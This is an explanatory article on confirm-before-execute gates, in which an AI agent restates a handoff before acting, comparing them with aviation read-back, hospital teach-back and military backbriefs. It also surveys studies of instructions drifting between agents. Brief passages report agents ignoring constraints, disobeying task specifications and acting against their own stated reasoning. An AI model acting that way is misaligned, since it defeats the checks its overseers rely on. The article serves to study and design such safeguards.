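# Confirm-before-execute gates in multi-agent AI systems

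## What a confirm-before-execute gate is

A confirm-before-execute gate is a step in a multi-agent AI system that keeps an agent from acting on an instruction until the agent has stated what it takes the instruction to mean and a person or program has compared that restatement with the original. If they match, the agent proceeds; otherwise, the sender corrects the misunderstanding or cancels the task. Pilots, nurses and soldiers have long used a similar check, called read-back, for spoken orders. The evidence is thinner for AI agents. No controlled trial appears to have isolated the restatement step, so the case for it rests largely on evidence for similar techniques, such as clarifying questions and checked lists of requirements.

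### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

An agent is a program built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It reads messages, decides what to do and acts through tools, for instance by searching the web or changing a database record. In its engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the AI company Anthropic defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

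Several agents can share a job. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, distinguishes five ways to arrange the agents. In the hierarchical arrangement, agents at the top plan and supervise while agents below do the detailed work. The agent that splits up the task is the orchestrator, and the agents that get the parts are workers (many developers say "subagents"). A handoff is the message or document by which one agent passes work to another. The agent that writes it is the sender, and the agent that has to carry out the work is the receiver.

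Most handoffs are written in ordinary prose, which can be ambiguous. In an early version of its research system, Anthropic let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic fixed this by having each handoff include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, traces the problem to the natural-language interface, where correct specification depends on how the orchestrator words the task and there is no typed contract to fall back on.

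A worker that finds its handoff unclear often has no other source of information. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context (the text a model can see while it works). It has its own standing instructions, but the only thing it gets from the parent agent is the prompt the parent wrote. The exception is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far. Developers isolate subagents because long contexts cost more to process and can make models less accurate. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the documentation of a rival toolkit, describes a different design, in which the receiving agent takes over the conversation and sees all of it unless the developer filters it.

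Because workers are isolated, a worker may have only a mistaken handoff to go on. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested language models on lists of facts to find on the web. In some runs, an orchestrator had to pass each item to a separate worker. One item was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The orchestrator, running GPT-5, sent its worker a request for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The worker returned 2015, which is correct for the song but doesn't help the person who asked about the novel.

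*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) treats misunderstandings that neither party notices as the central problem, because they do the most harm. In its invented example, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry but doesn't specify whether the letter should prepare an action or order it. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, the ministry's own assistant parses the letter as a directive, and the minister takes the lack of hedging in the summary as a sign of urgency. Each mistake is ordinary, but they add up because no step includes a chance to correct the one before. A gate is one way to restore that chance.

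### The four steps

For example, an orchestrator tidying up a company's customer records might send a worker this handoff: "Archive accounts inactive for 12 months. Leave out any with an open dispute. Delete nothing until finance approves." With a gate, the exchange runs as follows.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task, and what the sender knows of the wider request | A handoff |
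| Restatement | The handoff, and anything else the receiver can see | The receiver's account of what it is to do, with no action taken yet |
| Comparison | The restatement and the original instruction | A match, or a flag that names the difference |
| Release, repair or refusal | The result of the comparison | Leave to act, a correction for the receiver to restate, or a stop |

This restatement should pass: "I will move accounts with no activity in the past 12 months to the archive, except accounts with an open dispute. I will not delete anything unless finance has approved it." It changes the wording but keeps the action, the exception and the ban on deleting without approval.

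Now suppose the worker replies: "I will archive every account with no activity in the past 12 months, and I will delete nothing until finance approves." This reads just as well and keeps the clause about deletion, which sounds the most dangerous, but it omits the exception for open disputes. A worker that acted on it could archive accounts that are still in dispute. Someone who read only the restatement would not notice the omission, so the gate needs to compare the restatement with the original instruction.

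The checker, which makes the comparison, can be the sender, a third agent, an ordinary program or a person. What the checker compares against matters as much as who it is. In the song example, a worker could have restated its handoff perfectly ("find the release year of the Lord Huron song"), and a checker with only the handoff would have passed it. A checker with the user's request could have noticed that the user never mentioned a song. A gate between orchestrator and worker therefore protects against misreadings of the handoff, but it can protect against a bad handoff only if the comparison includes the original request.

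A flag starts a repair round. The sender points out the missing exception, the worker restates the whole instruction, and the checker compares again. If the comparison shows that the handoff itself was ambiguous or wrong, the sender has to rewrite it. Designers need to cap the number of rounds, or the two agents could go on correcting each other indefinitely. When the rounds run out, the gate blocks the task and reports why. It should also block the task if the checker crashes or returns no verdict. Engineers call this failing closed, meaning that the task doesn't run when there is doubt. The delay does little harm to an archiving job that can wait until tomorrow.

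The hold has to prevent the worker from acting before the release. If the worker can already use the archiving tool while it writes its restatement, and the only safeguard is an instruction in its prompt to wait, then the gate depends on the same agent whose understanding is in question. A stronger design withholds the tool until the release.

Even a good pass through the gate leaves some ambiguity unresolved. "Inactive" could mean no logins or no purchases, and a restatement that says "no activity" doesn't specify which. How much a restatement reveals depends a great deal on its form. A worker can also restate an instruction correctly and then do something else.

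### Confirmations that do a different job

Many messages in agent systems look like confirmation. The most common is the delivery acknowledgement, which shows only that a message arrived. For example, when a worker runs in the background under Anthropic's toolkit, the orchestrator gets back the same status, "async_launched", whether the worker has kept the exception for disputes or lost it.

Other checks concern ability. An orchestrator can match a task to a worker by reading a short description of what each worker does, and a developer can restrict each worker to certain tools. Both help the task reach a worker that can do it, but a worker that can archive accounts can still archive the wrong ones.

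Clarifying questions come much closer, but *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that capable agents ask them reliably enough to make a gate unnecessary. Huang and colleagues blurred or removed part of the information in each of 48 computer tasks, either the goal, the context or the constraints (the rules about what the agent may do). They then ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools). Agents obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs with full information, 46.6% when the constraints were vague, and 4.7% when they were missing, yet they finished the work about as often in all three cases. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked a clarifying question in only about one run in ten, averaged over all the incomplete versions. Huang and colleagues estimated that even if every question had brought a full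 answer, compliance under vague or missing constraints would have averaged only about 30%.

A receiving agent asks a question only when it has doubts, and an agent that has lost a constraint has no particular reason to doubt. A gate requires a restatement whether or not the agent has doubts. *AM-Bench* didn't test any gates, so its experiment isn't direct evidence that they work. The experiment also shows a limit on what gates can catch. If the sender never mentions a rule, the restatement will leave it out too, and only a checker that knows the rule from another source can notice that it's missing.

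A permission prompt is a request to be allowed to do something. The benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) distinguishes this from asking what the user wants. Its simulated user answers a question about what the user wants with a one-sentence explanation, but refuses if the agent seeks permission for something outside its authority. People easily confuse permission with confirmation because the answer to both requests can be "yes". If the worker asks, "May I archive these 4,000 accounts?", a busy manager who approves has authorised the action without learning whether the disputed accounts are on the list. People can also mistake a confirmed understanding for permission. The archiving instruction requires finance's approval, and a worker that correctly restates "delete nothing until finance approves" has shown that it understands the condition, but finance still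 hasn't approved anything.

### Grounding

The theory behind these gates predates language models and concerns communication between people. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that saying something to someone doesn't communicate it until both parties have established that it was understood. They call this process grounding and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance to B, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will believe B has understood once A registers the evidence.

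The gate fits this account quite well. The handoff is the presentation, the restatement is B's evidence, and the comparison is when A registers that evidence. The software records a verdict in place of the mutual belief that Clark and Brennan describe.

They also set out four states that B might be in. B may not have noticed that A said anything (state 0), may have noticed but not heard it correctly (state 1), may have heard the words correctly without grasping what A meant (state 2), or may have understood (state 3). A delivery acknowledgement is evidence of state 1 at most. A word-for-word echo shows that B heard the words correctly (state 2). For evidence of state 3, the sender needs a response that would have been different if the receiver had misunderstood.

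According to Clark and Brennan, people in conversation look for positive evidence that they have been understood. If they only watched for signs of trouble, they would often accept things with little justification. An "uh huh" is weak evidence, but a relevant next turn is usually very good. If A asks a question and B gives a fitting answer, the answer shows how B took the question. A worker agent's next turn, however, is normally the job itself, so if it misread the instruction, the first good evidence is a disputed account in the archive. With a gate, the worker shows how it understood the instruction before it acts, when a message is still enough to correct a mistake.

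*GenCoord* (2026), a system for pairs of embodied agents, allows two forms of confirmation that differ in strength. One agent proposes a division of tasks, and its partner either accepts the proposal by referring to it or submits a matching version. A controller then finalizes the agreement. Accepting by reference is little more than an acknowledgment. A matching version gives the controller more evidence that the partner has worked through the proposal, although an agent could copy one without doing so.

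If every message needed its own confirmation, the exchange would never end, because each confirmation is also a message that somebody might misunderstand. Clark and Brennan point out that in conversation the chain soon ends, because some kinds of evidence of understanding, such as a fitting next turn, need no separate acceptance. Under a gate's rules, the worker restates the instruction and any correction to it, but nobody restates the release, so the chain ends there.

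The medium also matters, because people talking face to face can interrupt and fix things as they go. Clark and Brennan observe that in letters and email, corrections by the other party take more effort, so writers work harder on the message before they send it. Handoffs between agents resemble email, and Anthropic's fuller handoffs likewise put more work into the initial message. Designers who add a gate instead assume that one more exchange between programs adds little enough overhead to be worthwhile.

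One study suggests that designers shouldn't count on AI agents to ground their messages unprompted. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents divide a pool of resources to complete private projects, using only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information. When the two agents' goals were fully compatible, pairs that could exchange messages found the best joint plan in 70.2% of rounds, against 39.7% for pairs that couldn't. The pairs that could talk still missed the best plan in about three rounds in ten, and one recurring fault was that agents lost track of commitments from one turn to the next. Bargaining is harder than taking an instruction, so the figures don't carry over directly.

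Agents also tend to overestimate what their reader knows. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 480 replies from eight models to the people they were working for. They found 54% unusable, mostly because the replies pointed to material the person had never seen or used labels the agent had made up. The replies came from long collaborations, which give an agent time to build up a private vocabulary, so a restatement at the start of a job should have less of this problem. But if a worker says it will "run policy B on the stale cohort" without defining those terms, the checker can't compare the plan with the request.

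*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), whose model the 1991 chapter builds on, sets the standard for evidence as understanding "well enough for current purposes". Perfect understanding is never available, and how much is enough depends on the purpose. A nod is enough for gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated telephone numbers back digit for digit more than 70% of the time, because a nearly correct number is useless. Both standards can apply within a single instruction. The orchestrator can accept the gist of "archive", but the restatement must keep the exception for disputes and the ban on deleting intact.

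## Read-back among pilots, hospital staff and soldiers

Rules require pilots to repeat instructions, whereas callers to directory enquiries repeat telephone numbers out of habit. Researchers have used recordings of pilots' radio traffic to count how often the check fails. Hospitals and armies have their own versions of the practice, but these have been measured less.

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, requires pilots to read back the safety-related parts of a controller's spoken instructions. According to *Read-back or Hear-back*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, these include route clearances, altimeter settings and any instruction to enter, cross, land on, take off from or hold short of a runway. ICAO's *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper that Pakistan presented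 at a regional meeting, adds that controllers must listen for discrepancies and correct them, and that the read-back rule also covers drivers on the airfield.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) words some of its guidance more softly. Its manual for pilots, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, says that pilots in the air "should" read back altitudes, assigned headings and runway assignments. The FAA's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* makes pilots responsible for reading back instructions to hold short of a runway, and controllers responsible for making sure that read-backs are correct. These duties overlap on purpose, so that one party can make up for the other's failure. The FAA still holds responsible whoever was the initiating or principal cause of a misunderstanding, even when the other party was checking.

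A pilot may read an instruction back wrongly, and the controller may then fail to notice. Four studies from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center counted both failures on tapes of ordinary traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered flights between airports, and *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered take-offs and landings. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered the airspace around large airports, where controllers line up arrivals and departures. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covered flights between airports handled by a single centre.

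| Study | Setting | Hours of tape | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Of these, missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi | En route, 1993 | 47 | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi | Towers, 1994 | 48 | 8,444 | 19 (0.2%) | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues | Approach control, 1996 | 48 | 9,409 | 81 (0.9%) | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues | En route, 2017 | 10 | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) |

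Across the four studies, there were 136 wrong read-backs in about 22,600 instructions, or 0.6%. Controllers missed 44 of the 136, about one in three, so roughly one instruction in 500 ended with a wrong read-back that nobody corrected. The miss rates for single settings are based on very few cases (three more misses would have doubled the 1993 figure), and the pooled rate combines quite different kinds of work.

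The 0.6% mostly reflects how well pilots hear and remember instructions, rather than how well read-back works. Controllers do the checking, and the tapes suggest they catch about two in three incorrect read-backs. That rate probably overstates how often misunderstandings in general are caught, because it covers only those that showed up in a read-back. In the approach-control study, pilots answered 5% of instructions with a bare acknowledgement such as "roger" and gave no reply to 2%, which left the controller nothing to compare. One pilot read back the correct radio frequency and then dialled the wrong one. The counts also exclude false alarms, in which a controller mistakenly challenged a correct read-back.

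#### What controllers miss

In the approach-control study, controllers missed 16 of 29 wrong headings and 5 of 10 wrong speeds, but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes and 5 of 21 wrong frequencies. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers may do better with altitudes and frequencies because they assign the same ones over and over. An unusual value then stands out even to a controller who is half listening. A heading can be almost anything, so controllers have to remember which one they assigned.

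Some read-back errors are easy to miss. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot swapped the two numbers in the read-back, and the controller missed it. In the 1993 study, a controller assigned an altitude, an altimeter setting and a speed of 200 knots, and the pilot read back 300 knots and a garbled altimeter setting. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but missed the speed, so a checker who finds one error apparently can stop looking for others.

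Cardosi gives two reasons why controllers miss read-back errors. People tend to hear what they expect to hear, and during the read-back a busy controller's attention may already be on the next instruction. She concludes in her 1993 report that nobody should expect controllers to catch every error while doing the rest of their job.

The tapes also show confusion about who is speaking to whom. In the approach-control study, pilots answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used in 79 cases, and 53% of these went uncorrected. Most were probably slips of the tongue. But in one case a controller told flight 203 to turn left and descend, and flight 785 of the same airline accepted the instruction and read it back correctly. A gate that compares only the wording of a task would likewise fail to catch the wrong worker accepting it.

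#### Omissions and long messages

These error counts leave out omissions, which matter for AI agents. The researchers counted a read-back as wrong if the pilot said something different from what the controller had said. If the pilot left something out, they counted it separately as a "partial read-back". In the approach-control study, 26% of instructions received a partial read-back. The worker agent that restated the archiving task without its exception for open disputes made this kind of mistake, which would not have counted as an error under the rules of the tape studies.

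Stricter scoring gives a much higher error rate. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) examined 51 hours of busy en route traffic from 2006 and counted omissions as faults. By that standard, about 71% of pilots' responses were faulty; 67.4% only left something out, and about 4% changed the content, for instance by swapping digits. Many of the omissions were surely harmless, since the scoring covered each part of an instruction down to the digits of a radio frequency, so the figure doesn't mean that seven in ten pilots misunderstood their instructions. The read-back error rate depends heavily on whether omissions count, and anyone who measures a gate between agents will also have to decide whether to count them.

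Longer instructions tend to produce more errors, though the pattern is less consistent than the reports' summaries suggest. In the 1993 study, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. In approach control, the error rate rose from 0.7% for instructions with one piece of information to 3.6% for those with five. It fell back to 0.7% for those with six, but that figure is based on only two errors. The link between length and errors was weaker still for towers. Cardosi and colleagues point out that pilots can often predict much of a long approach instruction, which makes it easier to remember than its length suggests. Prinzo and colleagues recommend that controllers include at most three topics in a transmission and give route clearances separately.

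#### Read-back and questions

Pilots can also ask the controller to repeat something, and in all four Volpe studies they did so more often than they read an instruction back wrongly. The approach-control tapes have 127 such requests and 81 wrong read-backs, and the Kansas City tapes have 28 and 9. So pilots usually notice when they are unsure, and read-back is a second check that catches misunderstandings when they felt no doubt. If AI agents ask as seldom as they did in *AM-Bench*, a gate between them would have to catch a larger share of misunderstandings than read-back does in aviation.

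Read-back may also discourage questions. According to Cardosi, some pilots who are unsure of a clearance read back what they think they heard and hope the controller will catch any mistake. She advises against this because asking directly is safer than relying on a busy controller. None of these studies compares traffic with and without read-back, so they don't measure how many errors the practice prevents overall. Controllers in the studies did correct 92 wrong read-backs that they would have had no chance to hear without the practice.

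### Medicine

Hospitals openly borrowed read-back from aviation. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) presents aviation's rule as a model for laboratories that telephone urgent results to wards. In 2003, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, had included read-back of spoken orders and telephoned results in its patient safety goals.

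Read-back is now routine in many laboratories. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* reports on 3,545 critical results from 121 institutions, and 96% of the calls included a read-back. Half of the results reached someone within four minutes of being known, so the practice seems compatible with speed. But the 96% figure measures only how often staff repeated the result. The aviation tapes are useful because they also show how often people repeated a message wrongly and whether the speaker noticed.

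Trauma teams use a version with an extra step, known as closed-loop communication. The leader addresses an order to a particular person ("Sam, give one gram of tranexamic acid"), Sam repeats it, the leader confirms, and Sam reports when the drug is in. Because it includes this final report, the loop covers more than a confirm-before-execute gate does. If closed-loop orders get done faster, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the repetition, the leader's choice of a named person, or calmer teams that both communicate better and work faster.

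I-PASS, a programme for handing over patients at a change of shift, has the best-known results in this area. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor summarises the handover, asks questions and restates the main things to do. This is closer to an agent's restatement than a pilot's read-back is, because the doctor has to select and rephrase. A study of nine children's hospitals, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014, found that medical errors fell by 23% after the programme began. But the programme also included the standard format, training in communication, observation of handovers with feedback, and a campaign to keep the practice going. Since every hospital adopted all of these, the study can't show how much of the improvement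 came from the receiver's synthesis.

Teach-back applies the same idea to patients. A nurse who has explained a new medicine asks the patient to say in his own words how he will take it, and explains again if the answer is wrong. Repeating "twice a day with food" proves little, whereas "one with breakfast and one with dinner" shows that the patient has turned the instruction into a plan. Clinics often introduce teach-back together with plainer language and better leaflets, so its own effect is hard to isolate, as with I-PASS.

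### The military

Army orders are longer than the instructions pilots receive and leave more to the recipient's judgement. The US Army uses two checks. In a confirmation brief, given straight after receiving an order, a subordinate tells the commander what he or she understands the task and its purpose to be. This can reveal a misunderstanding before anyone spends time on planning. Once the subordinate has made a plan, he or she gives a backbrief explaining how the unit will carry out the mission, which can reveal a misunderstanding that only becomes visible in the plan.

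Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether officers who had been through this process would act as their commander wanted. Four battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a simulated operation, each with a statement of the commander's intent (what the operation is for and what it should achieve). Each battalion had four company commanders, who wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander. The researchers then presented them all with two unexpected events. In one, the enemy blocked a company from completing its mission, but the company could still serve the battalion's wider aim. In the other, the company succeeded earlier than expected and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander stated what he expected each of his company commanders to do. The company commanders said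 what they would do, thinking aloud on video.

Of the 32 decisions compared, the battalion commanders judged that 17 (53%) matched their intent. After reviewing the recordings, Shattuck and Woods accepted only 11 (34%). In three of the six they rejected, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the right action by luck. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but he had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

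Those last three cases should worry anyone who designs a gate. The checkers accepted answers that differed in substance from their own, even though their own intent was at stake and they had time and a recording to watch. The lucky matches point to another weakness, since people can agree on what to do without noticing that they disagree about why. Asking for the purpose as well as the action might have exposed some of these matches.

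The 34% doesn't measure how often subordinates understand military orders in general, because the researchers designed the surprises so that the written plan would no longer suffice, and they tested only sixteen company commanders. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the backbrief, so the backbrief's effect could have been large or nil. It does show that backbriefing the plan didn't guarantee agreement once the plan stopped fitting the situation. Company commanders who matched their superior's intent tended to refer to the intent statement, while those who didn't generally ignored it. The time they had served under the same commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months, made no evident difference.

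### What carries over to AI agents

Agents that communicate in text avoid many of the problems of radio, such as mishearing each other, talking over each other or struggling with an accent. Aviation partly shows which errors remain, because controllers can now send some instructions to the cockpit as text. Lennertz and colleagues regard these messages as immune to errors in giving or hearing a read-back, and eight of the nine wrong read-backs on their tapes involved radio frequencies, which are easy to send as text. But they note that a controller can still send a clearance by mistake and a pilot can misread one. Agents can be expected to make the same kinds of error, and a prose handoff leaves much more room for interpretation than a clearance does.

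The case for copying the pilot's form of read-back is weaker in a text channel, because the words have almost certainly arrived and repeating them adds little. Better models are I-PASS, in which the receiver synthesizes the information, and teach-back, in which patients explain it in their own words. The aviation figures, however, come from read-back by repetition, the form that agents need least.

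The finding about long messages may not apply to agents either, at least not for the same reason. A pilot has to remember the instruction, whereas an agent can usually still see the handoff when it restates it. The danger for agents is closer to the error Prinzo and colleagues counted, a restatement that is accurate but incomplete.

Software is also less affected by fatigue and rank. A program that compares restatements doesn't get tired towards the end of a shift or start thinking about the next aircraft. A junior doctor may hesitate to ask a consultant to repeat an order, whereas software can require a restatement from every receiver, however senior the sender. These advantages make the check more likely to happen, but the example of the battalion commanders shows that even a careful check can still go wrong.

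Shared training could help or hurt. Pilots and controllers learn the same phraseology, which makes them easier to understand but also leads them to expect certain messages. Two agents that run on the same model may have far more in common than a pilot and a controller do, so the receiver may be more likely to interpret a vague phrase as the sender meant it. But if the sender misread the user's request, a receiver with the same habits may accept the mistaken handoff without noticing anything odd. The human studies offer little guidance on which effect is larger.

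Read-back in aviation usually isn't a strict gate, because the FAA expects pilots to comply promptly once they receive a clearance. A controller who hears nothing wrong in the read-back usually moves on without confirming it, so the pilot can't tell whether the controller checked it or barely heard it. If the controller misses an error, they may still see the aircraft stray on radar and call it back. An agent that deletes records may have no such second observer, so there is a stronger case for making its gate fail closed.

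## How instructions change as they pass between AI agents

Instructions can change as they pass between AI agents, even though the messages themselves rarely get garbled. An agent may rewrite an instruction before passing it on, or the receiver may interpret it differently than the sender intended. In a large task, instructions may be rewritten many times, because an orchestrator may hand part of the task to another orchestrator, which splits it again and writes new instructions for its own workers.

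### Relay experiments

Researchers have studied rewriting with versions of the game of telephone, in which each player passes on what the last one said. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, an early example, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models repeatedly translate English texts into another language and back. One news report was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. Texts that went through French stayed much closer to the originals. A stricter prompt and less randomness in the model's choice of words also reduced the distortion.

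Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested something closer to a handoff. Zeng generated briefs for imaginary jobs in software, incident response and logistics, each with twelve facts such as the name of the person in charge, a budget, a deadline or a prohibition. Six agents then rewrote each brief in turn. Each agent saw only the previous version and was told to pass on the complete handoff.

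When a capable model (DeepSeek-v4-flash) did the rewriting, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six rewrites in every format Zeng tried, from free prose to JSON with six fixed labels. Prose did best when the prompt also told agents to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word. Every fact then survived, and the messages were about a quarter shorter than the JSON ones. Zeng also tried having the agents decide at each step what was most urgent and why. They wrote 24–53% more, but accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so the extra task had little effect on this model's accuracy, unlike the busy controller's.

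A much smaller model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) lost far more. In prose with the added instruction, 96% of the facts were right after one rewrite and 82% after six. With JSON, only 80% were right after one rewrite, apparently because the small model struggled to sort a brief into fixed fields, but accuracy fell only about five more points over the next five. In the worst format, 61% were right after six. Developers put small models in these positions to save money, and Zeng advises them to choose a format that suits the weakest model in the chain.

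In another test with the small model, Zeng replaced the name of the person in charge with a wrong one after the third rewrite. Three rewrites later, the wrong name was still there in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name survived in unaltered chains. No agent could have corrected it, because nothing else in the brief contradicted it. As in the song example, a checker that had only the last worker's handoff would miss the mistake.

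Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found much heavier losses, even though the model they used was not tiny. In each of 100 separate chains, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on a 195-word news article about library renovations 100 times. Of 26 details in the article, an average of 8.8 (34%) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text stabilized. Names and other basic facts of the story tended to persist, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader restored almost nothing.

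The two experiments differ in their models, texts and chain lengths, but the prompts probably explain much of the gap between their results. Zeng's agents had to pass on everything, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara asked theirs to share "the important parts". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate human groups, provides direct evidence that such wording matters. The auditors reran a telephone game with 15 agents. The original prompt had told agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", and without that phrase, messages drifted significantly faster. A third version told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Its results weren't significantly different from those without the phrase, but the difference was close enough to significance that the two versions may not be equivalent.

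The results of a relay experiment therefore depend partly on its prompt, and neither prompt describes an orchestrator's job very well. An orchestrator has to turn somebody's request into a task for a particular worker, which means deciding what that worker needs to know. Zeng mentions a study of delegation in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that collapses like this happen when each stage transforms the content instead of copying it. If that's right, ordinary handoffs lose more than Zeng's did, though how much more is hard to say because it depends on the task and the model.

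It also matters which details go missing. In the archiving job, "accounts", "12 months" and "finance" are the kind of concrete items that tended to survive in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. The risk is losing the words that connect them, such as "leave out" and "until". The evidence from those chains is only suggestive, because a hedge in a news story isn't the same as a condition in an order, but *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) deals with handoffs in which a summary turns an instruction to stop into a caveat. A person reading the result may not suspect a problem. Ghafouri and Ferrara's human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, even though they remembered fewer of the facts.

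Better prompts may not help when agents have to pass on something they are still working out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. A single agent played eight rounds of a game and kept its whole history. In a separate setup, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters, which was enough to state the rules in full. All six models tested learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four.

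The gap disappeared when each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, so changing players wasn't the cause. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could also consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games where it had been largest. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference. This suggests that an agent in the middle of a chain should write its handoff from the user's request and the record of the work rather than from the last agent's summary of them.

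### Failures in whole systems

Relay experiments measure how a message changes, but the change may be harmless. Researchers have read the logs (usually called traces) of failed systems to find out how often misunderstandings cause a job to fail.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in 1,642 traces into 14 types, using a classification called MAST. Failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8% of the failures, disobeying the task specification for 11.8%, withholding information from another agent for 0.85%, and acting in contradiction to the agent's own stated reasoning for 13.2%.

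A gate could help with failures to ask for clarification, since a worker that guesses at an unclear instruction may reveal the guess when it restates the instruction. It could also help with some of the disobedience, but only where the agent had misread the specification. An agent that understood the specification and then ignored it would still pass. Even if a gate caught every failure in both categories, it would catch less than a fifth of all failures. It would do nothing about mismatches between reasoning and action, which were almost twice as common as failures to ask. These shares are only a rough guide, because mistaken handoffs may also have caused failures in other categories. Most of the systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o, and the shares may have changed since.

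Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used a larger set of traces from a different kind of system, in which agents debated. Each agent answered a question independently, saw the others' answers and could then revise its own, usually for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues classified the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round, sometimes giving a run several labels.

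| What went wrong | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The group failed to recover from an error or disagreement | 3,046 | 94.9% |
| Agents kept a wrong framing after a correction or alternative appeared (part of the row above) | 1,993 | 62.1% |
| An agent misunderstood the question | 351 | 10.9% |
| Agents interpreted the task differently from one another | 98 | 3.1% |
| An agent didn't share relevant information clearly | 29 | 0.9% |

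Debates are a poor guide to delegation, where misunderstanding may be a bigger problem than it appears to be here. The agents all answered the same question, so no orchestrator had to pass it on and risk losing part of it. The 29 cases of poor information sharing are therefore very weak evidence of how often handoffs lose information. Pitre and colleagues note that their traces don't properly cover software-development agents, or long jobs in which agents work mainly through files and tools.

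Errors of reasoning, which include misread questions, appeared in about 35% of both successful and failed debates. The big differences were in recovery, with agents keeping a wrong framing in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. An isolated worker has no peers to correct it, so a gate would provide a chance of correction that debating agents already have. But the failed debates show that agents can receive a correction and carry on as before, which is a good reason to make a worker restate the whole instruction after a correction.

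Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that ran on a single model with teams that mixed models. The single-model teams had fewer communication failures but more often failed to recover, so shared training may both help and hurt. The comparison is weak, however, because the two kinds of team worked on different questions.

### Where the faults arise

*AgentAsk* (2025) distinguishes four types of these errors at message handoffs, one of many ways to classify them. For a gate, it helps to sort them by where they arise, because that determines what information the checker needs. The table below sorts the errors in the archiving job this way.

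| Where the fault arises | Archiving example | Could a restatement reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sender never learned of a requirement | The user also wants to keep charities' accounts active, but the orchestrator never asked about other exceptions | Only if the checker knows about it from another source |
| The sender left something out or made something up | The user mentioned open disputes, but the handoff doesn't | Yes, if the checker has the user's request |
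| A relay altered the instruction | An agent in between shortens "delete nothing until finance approves" to "keep finance informed about deletions" | Yes, if the checker has the original handoff |
| The receiver misread its handoff | The worker overlooks the exception for disputes | Yes, if the checker has the same handoff |

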